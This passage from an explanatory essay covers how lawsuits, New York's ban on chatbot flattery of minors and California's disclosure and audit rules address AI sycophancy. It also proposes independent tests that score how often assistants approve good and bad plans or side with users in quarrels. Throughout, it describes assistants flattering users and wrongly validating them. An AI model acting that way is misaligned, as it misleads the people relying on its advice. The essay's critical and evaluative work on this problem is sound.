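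But it is too early to say how far the suits will restrain flattery. In December, KQED reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Under the states' main argument, a developer can reduce its legal risk either by making the product safer or by making fewer claims about safety. People also rarely sue unless they have suffered serious harm, and someone whose assistant made them slightly too sure of themselves in an argument with their sister has no case worth bringing.

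### Laws against flattering children

New York has gone further than the lawsuits by banning flattery itself for some users. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and from 1 January 2027 it will prohibit 12 categories of "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the ban also protects users whose age the company hasn't checked, and that the state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law isn't limited to products sold as companions, so it probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT.

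The New York legislature broadened the ban on flattery before passing it. An earlier version, in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applied only to outputs that put flattery or sycophancy "over the user's safety". The law firm Fox Rothschild says the passed version covers outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", with no mention of safety. As worded, the ban covers the mild validation that newspapers and courts miss.

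A regulator will have to decide which flattery is prohibited. An assistant that tells a 15-year-old "great question" is flattering them in some sense, but few people would want to fine its developer $25,000 for it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), said that several of the ban's categories are broadly worded or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

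The law could also discourage candour by accident. Fox Rothschild's list of prohibited outputs includes any framed as the AI's personal opinions. A cautious developer might therefore stop its assistant from telling a teenager "I think this essay is weak" as well as "I think this essay is brilliant". The assistant would then be like the adviser in Morris's problem, who avoids useful statements because of how they might look.

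California has relied more on disclosure and procedure. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind minors that they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't ban flattery. In September 2026, California added a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. These audits could reveal flattery to people other than the user being flattered, if the auditors test for it and someone publishes the results.

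These New York and California protections are mainly for children. Adults in New York may also benefit, because a company has to give adults whose age it hasn't checked the same assistant it gives children. But an adult who proves their age can have the flattering version.

### What buyers would need to see

A useful public score would have to measure how often an assistant agrees both with users who are right and with users who are wrong. The table compares two invented assistants judging business plans.

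| Assistant | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | A "yes" multiplies the odds that the plan is good by | A "no" multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 2 | 1.1 |

A's approvals and rejections are both more useful than B's, but a test that reported only how often each assistant approved bad plans would make B look three times as good. Morris's good advisers protect their reputation by rejecting everything. Publishing approval rates for both good and bad plans would remove the reward for doing so.

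Testers should score personal advice separately, because a model that corrects factual errors may still take the user's side in every quarrel. They could use paired stories like those in ELEPHANT, as long as both versions keep the important facts. They should also test the app that people use, because Klem and Peters found that the same assistant can score very differently on its website and through its developer interface.

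Someone other than the developer should run the tests, keep some of the questions secret, and repeat the tests after every update, including those that don't change the model's name, such as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

The tests would also have to be large. Suppose one assistant wrongly takes the user's side in 10% of quarrels and another in 12%. Someone who consulted each about 50 quarrels would typically see five mistakes from one and six from the other. Even a sensible user couldn't tell from this which assistant was worse. A tester would need about 3,800 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yet over ten million quarrels, the second assistant would wrongly take the user's side 200,000 more times.

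Some users would still choose the more agreeable assistant despite such a score. The score would be most useful to people who choose for others, such as employers, schools and parents, because bad advice harms them too and they aren't the ones being flattered. An employer could require a minimum score in its contract and check it after each update, so that flattery would cost the developer money even if none of the staff complained.
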